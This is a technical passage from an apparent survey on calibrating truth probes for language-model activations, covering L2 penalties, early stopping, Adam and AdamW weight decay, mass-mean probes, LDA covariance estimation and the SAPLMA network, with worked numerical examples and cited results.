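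Bai and colleagues' formula implies that a penalty should help when it shortens w without turning it too far from w*, although they did not analyse penalized probes. They also noted that the best penalty for accuracy might not be the best for calibration.

### How a stronger penalty reverses the error

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, derived exact results for the effect of the penalty in a similar model, in the limit of large n and d with a fixed ratio n/d. The activations are Gaussian with a length of about 1, and a label is positive when w*·x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ is above zero. Their λ corresponds to 1/C because their formulas add the penalty to the summed loss, although the objective printed in the paper averages the loss.

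At n = 5d, they computed the calibration error at scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for three noise levels (τ = 0, 0.5 and 2). As the penalty grew, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident. The penalty at which the error was zero differed only slightly between scores, so in this model a single well-chosen penalty can nearly calibrate the whole range of scores.

If the data are separable and the L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the length of w grows without limit. Only statements almost exactly on the dividing hyperplane then score 0.75, and half of these are true, so the calibration error is +0.25. If the penalty instead grows without limit, w shrinks to zero, and a statement needs an extreme activation on the true side to score 0.75. The few that do are almost all true, so the error is −0.25.

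These changes in confidence can come with almost no change in accuracy, so accuracy alone can give almost no reason to add a penalty. For n = 10d and τ = 0.5, the unpenalized classifier of Clarté and colleagues misclassified 17.4% of new examples. The best possible classifier trained on the same data, which averages over all weight vectors weighted by their probability given the data, misclassified 17.3%. The averaging classifier is exactly calibrated, while the unpenalized one was clearly overconfident.

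### Choosing the penalty by accuracy or by log loss

Researchers usually try several values of C and keep the one that does best on validation data. Choosing by log loss constrains the overall scale of the logits, but choosing by classification error does not.

Clarté and colleagues compared the two choices. At τ = 0.5, their error rates differed by only about 0.0001, but their confidence differed noticeably. In most of their settings, choosing by log loss gave a significantly less overconfident classifier, and even a mildly underconfident one when there were few examples per dimension. With many examples and noisy labels, however, choosing by log loss gave the more overconfident classifier.

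They also tried labels generated by a logistic model. Choosing λ by log loss gave a stronger penalty than choosing it by classification error, and both choices had a lower ECE than λ = 1 (C = 1), which gave overconfident scores. C = 1 encodes exactly the Gaussian distribution from which they drew the true weights, so even a penalty derived from the correct prior can be too weak for calibration. This happens because penalized logistic regression uses only the single most probable w and ignores the uncertainty about it. The averaging classifier also accounts for other plausible weight vectors, which pulls its probabilities towards 0.5.

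For truth probes on simple templates, validation accuracy may be near 100% over a wide range of C. The selected value of C then depends on a few borderline statements or on how the program breaks ties, so how close the scores are to 0 or 1 is nearly arbitrary.

Log loss is the better criterion for using the scores directly, but it is a compromise. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) studies penalized logistic regression on two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. In this model, a classifier is calibrated when the variance of its logits within each class equals the gap between the two classes' mean logits. For example, a classifier with a gap of 4 and a variance of 4 is calibrated. Doubling its weights w raises the gap to 8 and the variance to 16, so the correct log-odds are half of each logit.

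The rest of the log loss depends only on the direction of w, so rescaling w cannot remove it. In an example with 2,000 training points and 1,000 dimensions, Berta and colleagues found that this part and the calibration error were lowest at different values of λ, and that the λ with the lowest total log loss minimized neither. Choosing λ for the best direction and then correcting the length of w lowered the log loss by 2% in that example and by up to 25% in others. Either part could reach its minimum at the stronger penalty, depending on how the useful information was spread over the features.

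### How activations depart from the theory

These results assume Gaussian inputs and, except for the two-class model of *Rethinking Early Stopping*, equal variance in every direction. Activations from template datasets probably form clusters instead, such as one for statements about cities and another for translations. However, the formula for Δ_p only requires w·x and w*·x to be jointly Gaussian, which is often approximately true of sums over many entries.

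Li and Sur ran the closest test on real representations, using a correction that works for any convex penalty. They took 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts from MiniLM, a small language model, and generated artificial labels from a known w*. With 800 training posts, the correction lowered the ECE from 0.139 to 0.025, which suggests that the Gaussian formula can work well on text embeddings. The uncorrected ECE is not evidence of overconfidence, because they fitted the classifier without an intercept although the true model had one. For the correction, they had to use the true angle between w and w*, which they knew only because they had generated the labels. Their method of estimating this angle from data was unstable on real features.

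Unequal variances matter more once there is a penalty. A direction in which the activations vary little needs a larger weight to change the logit by a given amount, so the penalty shrinks weights more along low-variance directions. If truth is encoded in such a direction, a strong penalty may shorten w and also turn it away from w*. A strong enough penalty still makes the scores underconfident, but the change in direction also makes them rank the statements less well.

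The assumption of a single true direction may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a probe's direction and length are exactly right for statements about cities, but the correct direction for negated statements is 60 degrees away. If both correct vectors have length 1, 82% of the city statements with a score of 0.82 are true but, as in the earlier example, only about 66% of the negated ones are. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, 74% of all statements with this score are true. No single value of λ calibrates both groups. A stronger penalty could make the pooled scores roughly calibrated, but the probe would then be underconfident about cities and still overconfident about negations.

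Finally, the true relation between logit and probability may not be a sigmoid. Clarté and colleagues generated most of their labels with a slightly different curve, the cumulative Gaussian distribution. At τ = 0.5, an unpenalized classifier with unlimited data was overconfident at scores between 0.5 and about 0.94 and underconfident above that. Changing the length of w cannot remove this error either, because rescaling the logits does not turn one curve into the other.

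The behaviour at very strong penalties doesn't depend on these assumptions. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero, and an unpenalized intercept moves every score towards the share of true statements in the training data. That share is 0.5 for a balanced truth dataset, and 0.9 for a correctness probe on a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. A heavily penalized correctness probe can therefore give every answer a high score even if it contains no information about which answers are right.

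## Theory of early stopping as a limit on confidence

Gradient descent usually starts at or near w = 0, where every score is close to 0.5, and the weight vector grows during training. On separable data it would grow indefinitely, so stopping after a fixed number of steps limits the probe's confidence even without a regularization penalty. A researcher who trains a probe for 1,000 steps therefore limits its confidence, perhaps unintentionally.

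### Why stopping resembles a penalty

Write G(w) for the negative gradient of the training loss, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Each step of gradient descent adds η G(w) to the weights, where η is the step size. After t steps from zero,

w = ηt × (average of G over the t steps)

A penalized probe satisfies λw = G(w), so

w = (1/λ) × (G at the final w)

If λ = 1/(ηt), the two formulas differ only in where they evaluate the gradient. Early in training the gradient has hardly changed, so the two probes are nearly the same, and for balanced classes both point in the mass-mean direction. Later, the gradient shrinks as the scores approach the labels, so its average over the whole run is larger than its final value, and the stopped probe tends to be longer than the penalized one.

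In the two-point example, gradient flow stopped at t = 100 gives w = 4.57 and a score of 0.990, while the matching penalty, λ = 0.01, gives w = 3.36 and a score of 0.966. The odds for "true" are about 97 to 1 for the stopped probe and 29 to 1 for the penalized one. Stopping at t = 31 would produce the penalized probe's score, and a penalty of λ = 0.0022 would produce the stopped probe's score. The rule λ = 1/(ηt) therefore gives a rough idea of how strongly stopping limits the weights, but it doesn't reproduce the scores.

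*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how, for least-squares regression, early stopping can be made exactly equivalent to a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades during training. Along a principal direction in which the activations have variance v, gradient descent has learned a fraction of about 1 − exp(−ηtv) of the final weight after t steps, while a penalty of 1/(ηt) leaves a fraction ηtv/(1 + ηtv). When ηtv = 1, these are 63% and 50%. When ηtv = 0.1, both are between 9 and 10%. Both methods therefore favor high-variance directions, so early stopping, like a strong penalty, can turn w away from truth if the language model encodes truth in a low-variance direction.

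### How far the two can differ

Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved limits on the difference. They compare w_t, the weights after t steps from zero, with u, the minimum under the penalty λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and a small enough step size,

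‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

The angle between w_t and u is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u. These limits hold at every step, whether or not the data are separable.

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every vector v:

‖w_t − v‖²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(v) + ‖v‖²/(2ηt)

The inequality shows that gradient descent reaches a low loss without moving far from zero. The limit on the distance follows from setting v = u and using the convexity of the loss. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) develops inequalities of this kind into a general method for comparing optimizers to explicit penalties.

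The limits constrain confidence only loosely, though. Suppose a penalized probe gives a statement a logit of 2, and so a score of 0.88. A stopped probe in the same direction could give that statement any score from 0.76 to 0.999 and still be within the limits. A 45-degree angle between the two probes would also change the ranking of many statements.

The two paths can get much closer late in training. On separable data, Wu and colleagues show that one can choose a penalty for each t so that the distance between the two weight vectors shrinks to zero as t grows, even though both vectors become infinitely long. This requires the training points nearest the maximum-margin hyperplane to span the same space as all the training points, which is common when there are more dimensions than examples. When this condition fails, the distance can grow without limit, as it does in their counterexample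 with two training points that share a label.

### When stopping recovers the true probabilities

The main result of Wu and colleagues concerns the scores themselves. They assume that the activations are Gaussian, possibly with very different variances in different directions, and that each label is positive with probability σ(w*·x). They focus mainly on the case where two further conditions hold. First, the standard deviation of the true logit w*·x stays bounded, so even the true weights w* misclassify a substantial share of statements. Second, the activations vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so the training data are always separable. Under these conditions, unpenalized training must end in overconfidence.

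They measure calibration error as the average of (score − true probability)² over activations. This is stricter than the definition of calibration used so far, because the score has to match the true probability for each activation, not just on average among statements with the same score. A probe that always answers 0.5 is calibrated on a balanced dataset but has a large error by this measure.

In the theorem, gradient descent stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of a simplified version of the true weights w*, which keeps only the k directions that contribute most to the true logit. In the simplest case, it keeps all of them, and the threshold is the training loss of w* itself. This loss is substantial when the labels are noisy. For example, if the true logit has a standard deviation of 2, w* misclassifies 22% of statements and has an average log loss of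 about 0.46. A probe whose training loss is far below 0.46 must be fitting noise in the labels. The rule stops training at about 0.46, although further training could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

This rule also keeps the weight vector w short. Until the training loss falls below that of the comparison vector, the inequality above implies that w is at most twice as long as that vector. For weight vectors of limited length, the training loss is close to the loss on new data if there are enough examples. The stopped probe has a low training loss and a short weight vector, so its loss on new data is low too.

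The resulting bound on the excess log loss (the log loss on new statements minus that of the true weights) has two parts. The first falls roughly as 1/√n and grows with the length of the comparison vector. The second is the variance of the part of the true logit that the comparison vector leaves out. Both parts vanish if the comparison vector keeps more directions as n grows. Wu and colleagues also show that their calibration error, the mean squared difference between score and true probability, is at most half the excess log loss, so the scores approach the true probabilities. An excess log loss of 0.02 limits the root mean square difference to 0.1.

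By contrast, running gradient descent to convergence drives almost every score toward 0 or 1. The true probabilities stay strictly in between, so the calibration error cannot fall below some positive constant. The log loss on new statements grows without limit, as in the earlier result of Soudry and colleagues. Even if the weights pointed in exactly the right direction, making them infinitely long would give scores that typically differ from the true probabilities by about 0.27 when the true logit has a standard deviation of 2.

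Early stopping can also improve a probe's direction. Wu and colleagues studied problems where only a few directions matter and the number of dimensions is roughly n log n, where n is the number of training examples. In these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Going from a thousand examples to a million would lower this bound by only about 30%. A probe stopped at the right time needs far fewer examples to reach a small excess error.

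They illustrate both effects in a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The variance of the i-th dimension is 1/i², and w* has a weight of 1 on the first 100 dimensions and 0 on the rest. The true logit therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and even w* misclassifies about 29% of new examples. As gradient descent proceeds, the log loss and error rate on new examples come close to those of w*, then rise again as the classifier starts to fit every training label. This setup favours early stopping because the first ten dimensions account for 95% of the variance of the true logit, and gradient descent learns high-variance dimensions first.

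The stopping time in the theorem depends on w*, which nobody knows in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not a practical algorithm. They also note that earlier results for noiseless data imply no benefit from early stopping. Simple statements about cities may resemble such data.

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) study data that look more like a truth dataset, with one Gaussian cluster per class and a fixed share of flipped labels. They prove that, for several common patterns of variance across dimensions, no method can lower the excess error rate faster than suitably stopped gradient descent as n grows. Computing their stopping time also requires knowing the true parameters.

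Their rule can stop training at a point that is good for classification but leaves the probe overconfident. It stops when the weight vector is four times as long as a reference vector, while the weights with the lowest log loss on new data are at most twice as long as that reference vector. The stopped probe's weights are therefore at least twice as long as the best weights for log loss, even before allowing for errors in their direction. The theorem concerns only how fast the error rate falls, so it can hold even when the rule leaves the scores overconfident.

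### Stopping on validation data

Without knowing w*, researchers usually use validation data to choose when to stop. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), for example, trains probes on language models for five epochs, evaluates them every quarter of an epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

Berta and colleagues argue against this practice in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Log loss, like the Brier score, is the sum of calibration error and what they call refinement error, the loss that would remain if the scores were calibrated. In the invented test set of 1,000 statements, the probe with tripled weights has a log loss of 0.80, of which 0.57 is refinement error and 0.23 is calibration error, the only part that rescaling its weights can remove.

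As with the L2 penalty, calibration error and refinement error need not reach their minima together. In the pattern that Berta and colleagues call typical of deep learning, once the model separates the training data, further training pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. Calibration on new data gets worse, but refinement can still improve because the model is still learning to tell the classes apart. Validation loss is lowest between the two minima, when the scores are already overconfident and the ranking is not yet at its best.

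In the theory for penalized logistic regression, refinement error can also reach its minimum at a stronger penalty than calibration error does. This happens when a few informative features are mixed in with many poor ones. Truth probes may behave this way if truth takes up only a few of an activation's thousands of dimensions. The probe that ranks statements best would then be underconfident.

In both cases, Berta and colleagues propose stopping at the lowest refinement error and calibrating afterwards. To estimate refinement error, they fit a temperature on the validation data after every epoch and record the remaining validation loss. They keep the epoch where this loss is lowest, even if the raw validation loss has already risen.

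They tested the proposal on image classifiers, training two types of network ten times on each of three datasets. Fitting a temperature after ordinary early stopping lowered the test loss, and choosing the epoch by refinement error lowered it further. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy worked less consistently. The proposal also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were noisier and less clear on small or easy datasets.

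Truth datasets are often small and easy, so estimates of refinement error and validation accuracy may both depend on a handful of statements. Berta and colleagues warn about overfitting small validation sets and suggest cross-validation as one remedy. For truth probes, their argument against relying on raw validation loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that their alternative would do better.

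### What a published recipe does to the weights

Many probe recipes fix the number of training steps in advance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train logistic truth probes with the Adam optimizer for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. They subtract the mean activation and use no intercept. For their main model, activations have 4,096 entries and the training sets contain 700 to 1,400 statements, so the data are almost certainly linearly separable, and only the weight decay and the step count limit the size of the weights.

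The rule λ = 1/(ηt) would give λ = 1 for this recipe, but it applies to plain gradient descent. Adam divides the recent average gradient for each weight by that gradient's typical size, so at first every weight moves by about 0.001 per step, however small its gradient is. Over 1,000 steps each weight can move by roughly 1 at most, so the length of w is limited to about √4,096 = 64. This limit is weak, because if every entry of a true statement's activation differs from the mean by 0.02 in a consistent direction, the logit rises by about 0.08 per step at first and could reach 4 within about 50 steps.

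The effect of the weight decay depends on how the program applies it. Decoupled weight decay, used in the Adam variant AdamW, multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9999 at every step. Over the whole run, this shrinks a weight by about 10% if it was there from the start and by about 5% if it grew steadily. A 10% cut would lower a logit of 4 to about 3.6 and the score from 0.982 to 0.974.

The alternative is to add the gradient of an L2 penalty, 0.1w, to the gradient of the loss before Adam rescales it. The recipe then minimizes the penalized loss with λ = 0.1. For the cities set, which has 1,116 training statements, this corresponds to C = 0.009 in scikit-learn, a penalty more than 100 times stronger than the default. The theory of the penalty limits the length of the final w to 1.18/√λ, or about 3.7. Across 4,096 entries, this is an average of about 0.06 per weight, which Adam can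 reach in about 60 steps. So 1,000 steps are probably enough to get close to the penalized minimum.

An idealized example shows how much this matters. In it, all true statements have activation m after centring and all false ones have −m, where m has length 1 and entries of equal size. The last row is a rough estimate from following Adam's updates.

| Training for 1,000 steps at learning rate 0.001 | Final logit | Score for a true statement |
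|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, no decay | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Adam with an L2 term, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Adam with decoupled decay of 0.1 | about 6.5 | about 0.998 |

All three probes point in the same direction and classify every statement correctly. If 10% of new statements at m were false, the first two would be underconfident and the third overconfident.

Poulis and colleagues name Adam and cite its original paper, but they don't specify how the decay enters the update. In the Python library PyTorch, the optimizer named Adam adds an L2 term by default and AdamW decouples the decay, so the name suggests they used the L2 version but doesn't confirm it. The difference matters less for their results than for a reader who reuses the scores, because they evaluate probes by AUROC and by the angles between them, and neither measure depends on the length of w. However, the two versions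 may also differ in direction on real activations, which could affect both measures.

Other work confirms that the two kinds of decay are not interchangeable. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) trains small networks on modular addition and finds that reproducing Adam's results with AdamW generally takes about 1,000 times as much weight decay. The factor may be different for probes, but the same mechanism applies. Adam divides the L2 term by the typical size of the gradient, so when gradients are small, the term shrinks the weights much more than decoupled decay with the same coefficient.

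In some recipes, weight decay has little effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses AdamW for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003, which shrinks the weights by at most 0.03% over the run. Each weight can move by about 0.1, a tenth as far as in the recipe of Poulis and colleagues. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, tried decoupled decay of 0 and 0.1. For every probe, it selected 0 and the highest learning rate it tried, 0.005. With no decay or explicit penalty, the learning rate, its schedule and the number of steps limit how large the weights of such probes grow.

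## How the four probe families set the scale of their scores

Logistic regression adjusts the length of its weight vector to fit the labels, within the limits set by the penalty and the stopping time. Mass-mean probes and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead compute the weight vector directly from the averages and spread of the activations, so their scores are calibrated only if the resulting length happens to be right. MLP probes, which are small neural networks, fit the labels as logistic regression does, but with far more weights.

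### Plain mass-mean probes depend on the units of the activations

Write μ₊ for the mean activation of the true training statements, μ₋ for that of the false ones, and θ for the difference μ₊ − μ₋. The simplest mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark uses θ itself as the weight vector:

score = σ(θ·x)

where x is an activation after subtracting the dataset's mean. This probe has no training loop, penalty or stopping time. It also has no step that adjusts the length of θ to the labels.

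Doubling every activation doubles both θ and x, which quadruples every logit. The next table uses the earlier example of 4,096-dimensional activations, in which true and false statements lie at opposite points along a direction that accounts for 1% of the squared length. The last column repeats the scores of logistic regression with C = 1 and 1,000 statements.

| Activations | Average squared length | Plain mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
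|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | 1 | 0.505 | 0.84 |
| Raw, entries with standard deviation 0.1 | 41 | 0.69 | 0.989 |
| Standardized | 4,096 | within 10⁻³⁵ of 1 | 0.9998 |
| Raw, entries with standard deviation 3 | 36,864 | within 10⁻³¹⁹ of 1 | 0.99997 |

All eight probes classify every statement correctly. In the last two rows, the mass-mean score rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, and one false statement with that score would make the log loss infinite.

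Researchers still use the plain version. Li and Kim (2026) apply it to 25 language models in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* to test whether activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They classify a sentence as grammatical when θ·x is above zero, so the scale of the scores doesn't affect their accuracies. But a raw score of 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, because their activations may have different scales.

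To find the right length, suppose that true and false statements are equally common and that each class has a Gaussian distribution with variance s² in every direction. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of "true" = (‖x − μ₋‖² − ‖x − μ₊‖²)/(2s²) = θ·(x − m)/s²

where m is the midpoint between the two class means. The ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves a linear function of x. The correct logit is therefore the plain one divided by s², provided that x is measured from m. The plain probe is calibrated if s = 1, overconfident if s is larger and underconfident if s is smaller.

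At the mean of the true class, x − m equals θ/2, so the plain logit is half the squared distance between the class means. If that distance is 2 and the spread s is 2, the plain logit is 2 and the score is 0.88, but the correct logit is 0.5 and the correct score is 0.62. If the distance is 0.2 and s is 0.1, the plain logit is 0.02 and the score is 0.505, but the correct logit is 2 and the correct score is 0.88. Relative to their spread, the classes are twice as far apart in the second case, yet the plain probe's scores are much less extreme.

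Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If both classes share a covariance, the earlier calibration condition of Berta and colleagues still applies, so the variance of the logits within each class should equal the gap between the two mean logits. For a plain mass-mean probe, the gap is ‖θ‖² and the variance is ‖θ‖² times v, where v is the within-class variance of the activations along θ. Dividing the logit by v makes the two equal, which calibrates the probe, and v is easy to estimate from the training activations.

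This correction assumes that θ is accurate. With n/2 statements per class and variance s² in every direction, random error adds about 4ds²/n to the squared length of the estimated θ. For d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and s = 1, this adds 16.4. If the true class means are 2 apart, the true squared length is 4, so the estimated one is about 20.4. On new statements, the variance of the logits is about 20.4 but the gap between the two classes' mean logits is only about 4, so the logits are about five times too large. This error isn't visible on the training statements, where the gap is also about 20.4. Limited data can therefore make a mass-mean probe overconfident even though it never minimizes a loss.

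### Centring and the intercept

The log-odds formula subtracts the midpoint m from x, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes subtract the mean of the whole dataset. The two points coincide when half of the statements are true. Otherwise, the dataset's mean lies closer to the larger class, which shifts every plain logit by −(π − ½)‖θ‖², where π is the share of true statements. Unequal class frequencies also add log(π/(1 − π)) to the correct log-odds.

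Both errors can matter for a correctness probe on a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. Let the class means again be 2 apart, with s = 1. At the mean activation for right answers, the correct logit is 2 + log 9 = 4.2, which gives a score of 0.985, but a centred mass-mean probe without an intercept gives 0.60. At the mean activation for wrong answers, the probe gives 0.03 instead of the correct 0.55. Its logits are all 3.8 too low, and rescaling the weights cannot fix that. Berta and colleagues therefore add an intercept when they calibrate probes on unbalanced or uncentred data.

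The same issue comes up when a researcher moves a probe to a new dataset and has to choose which mean to subtract. Subtracting the new dataset's mean works if half of its statements are true, while subtracting the old mean works if the activations have not shifted for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a change of text format.

### Why Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means

Marks and Tegmark proposed mass-mean probes because they were concerned that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a language model encodes truth. Suppose that a second feature varies independently of truth, and that the model encodes it along a direction that is not orthogonal to the truth direction. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction, which tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature. This tilt helps classification,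 but a mass-mean probe avoids it by using the difference between the class means, in which the second feature averages out.

One test added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's output moved towards the opposite answer. For probes trained on city statements from the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the mass-mean direction moved the output 77% of the way from "false" to "true", while adding the logistic regression direction moved it 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two were much closer, at 58% for mass-mean and 55% for logistic regression. Subtracting the direction from true statements in that model moved the output 99% of the way to "false" with logistic regression and 89% with mass-mean.

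The argument depends on the other feature being independent of truth. If the feature is more common in true statements than in false ones, it does not average out, and θ points partly towards it. The experiments also provide no evidence about the scale of the scores, because Marks and Tegmark rescaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. This rescaling removes any effect of the length of w.

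For new statements from the same dataset as the training statements, they accept that a tilted boundary classifies better. There they use

score = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class means. On other datasets, where the interfering features may vary differently, they use the plain formula. The same training set therefore produces scores on two different scales, depending on where one tests the probe. This does not affect their accuracies, but it could affect measurements of calibration such as those of Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, who reuse their implementation.

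### The corrected version is LDA

LDA assumes that the two classes are Gaussian with different means and the same covariance Σ. The log density of a class is then a constant minus ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Subtracting the false class from the true one cancels the terms that are quadratic in x. The result, which Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, gives in a slightly different form, is

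log-odds = θᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) + log(π/(1 − π))

When the classes are equally frequent, the last term is zero, and centring the activations makes m zero. The LDA formula then reduces to the corrected mass-mean formula, so the corrected mass-mean probe is LDA with equal class frequencies.

Doubling the activations doubles θ and x but quadruples Σ, so LDA's logits do not depend on the units. Marks and Tegmark describe the correction as transforming the activations so that every direction has within-class variance 1, then taking the plain mass-mean logit. After this transformation s = 1, so the plain formula gives the right length.

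They also prove that, for Gaussian classes and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. Their theorem fixes the length of w at 1, but without a penalty the lengths also agree, because the log-odds above have exactly the form that logistic regression fits.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the correction can change a score. Suppose true statements move the activation to (1, 0) and false ones move it to (−1, 0), and the two are equally common. A second feature adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), and that multiple has standard deviation 2. Each dimension also has independent noise with standard deviation 0.5.

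| Probe | Accuracy | Score at the mean of the true class | Share true among statements with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mass-mean | 78% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mass-mean divided by the variance along θ | 78% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LDA | 95% | 0.995 | 0.995 |

LDA's direction is about 34 degrees from the one that encodes truth, which lets it remove most of the second feature's effect. The last two probes are both calibrated, but one gives an activation a score of 0.77 and the other gives the same activation 0.995. Calibration fixes the length of w only for a given direction, so a calibrated score need not be the only reasonable probability for a statement.

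### Estimating the covariance makes LDA overconfident

In practice, LDA has to estimate Σ from the training activations. Let Σ̂ be the usual estimate, with ν degrees of freedom. For two classes, ν is the number of training statements minus 2, because the class means also come from the data. Even when Σ̂ is right on average, its inverse is too large on average. For Gaussian data,

average of Σ̂⁻¹ = ν/(ν − d − 1) · Σ⁻¹

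*Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) brought this result to the attention of astronomers, who were reporting error bars that were too small. *Matching Bayesian and frequentist coverage probabilities* (2021) traces the result to at least 1967. With ν = 1,000 and d = 500, the factor is 1,000/499, or about 2, so the average logit is about twice as large as it would be with the true Σ.

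Halving the logits would still leave this probe overconfident, because random errors in Σ̂ also turn w away from the best direction, and a probe with a worse direction should give less confident scores. When ν and d are large and the class means are exact, the calibration condition of Berta and colleagues implies that the logits are too large by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/ν)², which is 4 at d/ν = 0.5. The table assumes a class separation at which LDA with the true Σ would give a score of 0.88 at the mean of the true class.

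| d/ν | Average inflation of Σ̂⁻¹ | LDA's score at the class mean | Share true among statements with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.62 |

*Parameter inference with estimated covariance matrices* (2015) makes a related objection in cosmology, where the correction for average bias was standard. The corrected inverse still has random errors, so the uncertainties computed from it can be wrong. The table also leaves out errors in the estimated class means, which would make LDA even more overconfident.

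When d exceeds ν, Σ̂ has no inverse. As Hartlap and colleagues prove, ν independent deviations from the mean span at most ν directions, so the estimated variance in some other direction is exactly zero. This is closely related to the separability problem in logistic regression, where some w usually gives every training statement a logit of exactly 1 in favour of its label. Along that w, the class means differ but the activations within each class do not vary, so the LDA formula would divide by zero and give infinite logits.

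One remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ̂ with

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αv̄I

where v̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least αv̄, so the inverse exists. But in a direction where Σ̂ has zero variance, the inverse is 1/(αv̄), and reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that direction's contribution to every logit ten times larger. The choice of α therefore affects both the sharpness and the direction of the probe, much as λ does in logistic regression. At α = 1, the probe is a mass-mean probe with its logits divided by v̄. If activations vary more along θ than in the average direction, v̄ is too small a divisor and the probe is overconfident.

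A common automatic method, from Ledoit and Wolf, chooses α to make the covariance estimate as accurate as possible. An accurate estimate should help calibration, but the method does not check the scores against the labels.

The pseudo-inverse, another remedy, inverts Σ̂ only in directions with nonzero variance and ignores the others. If the true variance is the same in every direction, the pseudo-inverse is on average about ν²/(d(d − ν)) times the true inverse. With ν = 1,000, this factor is about 9 for d = 1,100 but only 0.08 for d = 4,096. So adding statements until ν approaches d can make the logits much larger. Hartlap and colleagues found in simulations that the bias depended strongly on the true covariance, and they advise against the pseudo-inverse when there are too few observations.

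### When the classes are not Gaussian

More data does not remove errors caused by the Gaussian assumption. Lakkapragada simulated four non-Gaussian distributions with 1,000 training examples each and compared LDA with a classifier that assumes the right type of distribution. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, but LDA's ECE was 3.1% to 5.8%, compared with 1.7% to 2.5% for the other classifier. In the one case tested with larger training sets, the gap remained at 10,000 examples.

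Logistic regression was nearly as well calibrated as the correct classifier on the three distributions where the true log-odds are a linear function of the input, which is all that logistic regression assumes. On the fourth, the log-odds depend on the cube of the input, and logistic regression's ECE was 4.1%, close to LDA's 4.5%. The simulations used artificial low-dimensional data, so they show that this kind of error exists but not how large it is for truth probes.

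LDA can also be underconfident on clearly separated classes. Suppose activations along the probe's direction are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.9 for true statements and from −1.9 to −0.1 for false ones. The variance within each class is 0.27, so LDA's logit is 2x/0.27. At x = 0.2 the score is 0.81, although every statement there is true. Unpenalized logistic regression would correctly push this score towards 1. LDA's score is lower because it models the classes as Gaussians with this variance, and their tails overlap.

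### The SAPLMA network

Many MLP probes follow SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. SAPLMA has three hidden layers, with 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an intercept and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer computes a logit from the last 64 values and applies a sigmoid. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the network has about 1.09 million weights and intercepts, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

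Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the network with Adam for five epochs on five topics and tested it on the sixth. On activations from layer 20 of the language model OPT-6.7b, the network's average training accuracy was 86.4%. It reached only 62.5% when they shuffled the labels, so they conclude that it lacks the capacity to overfit the training data completely.

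By Cover's count of separable labellings, a linear probe could almost certainly have fitted the shuffled labels perfectly, with at most about 5,500 training statements and 4,096 dimensions, if the activations were in general position. A ReLU network of this size can represent any linear probe, so it could have fitted them too. The low training accuracy more likely reflects the five-epoch limit on training. If so, that limit also kept the network's logits from growing further, and longer training would have produced a sharper probe.

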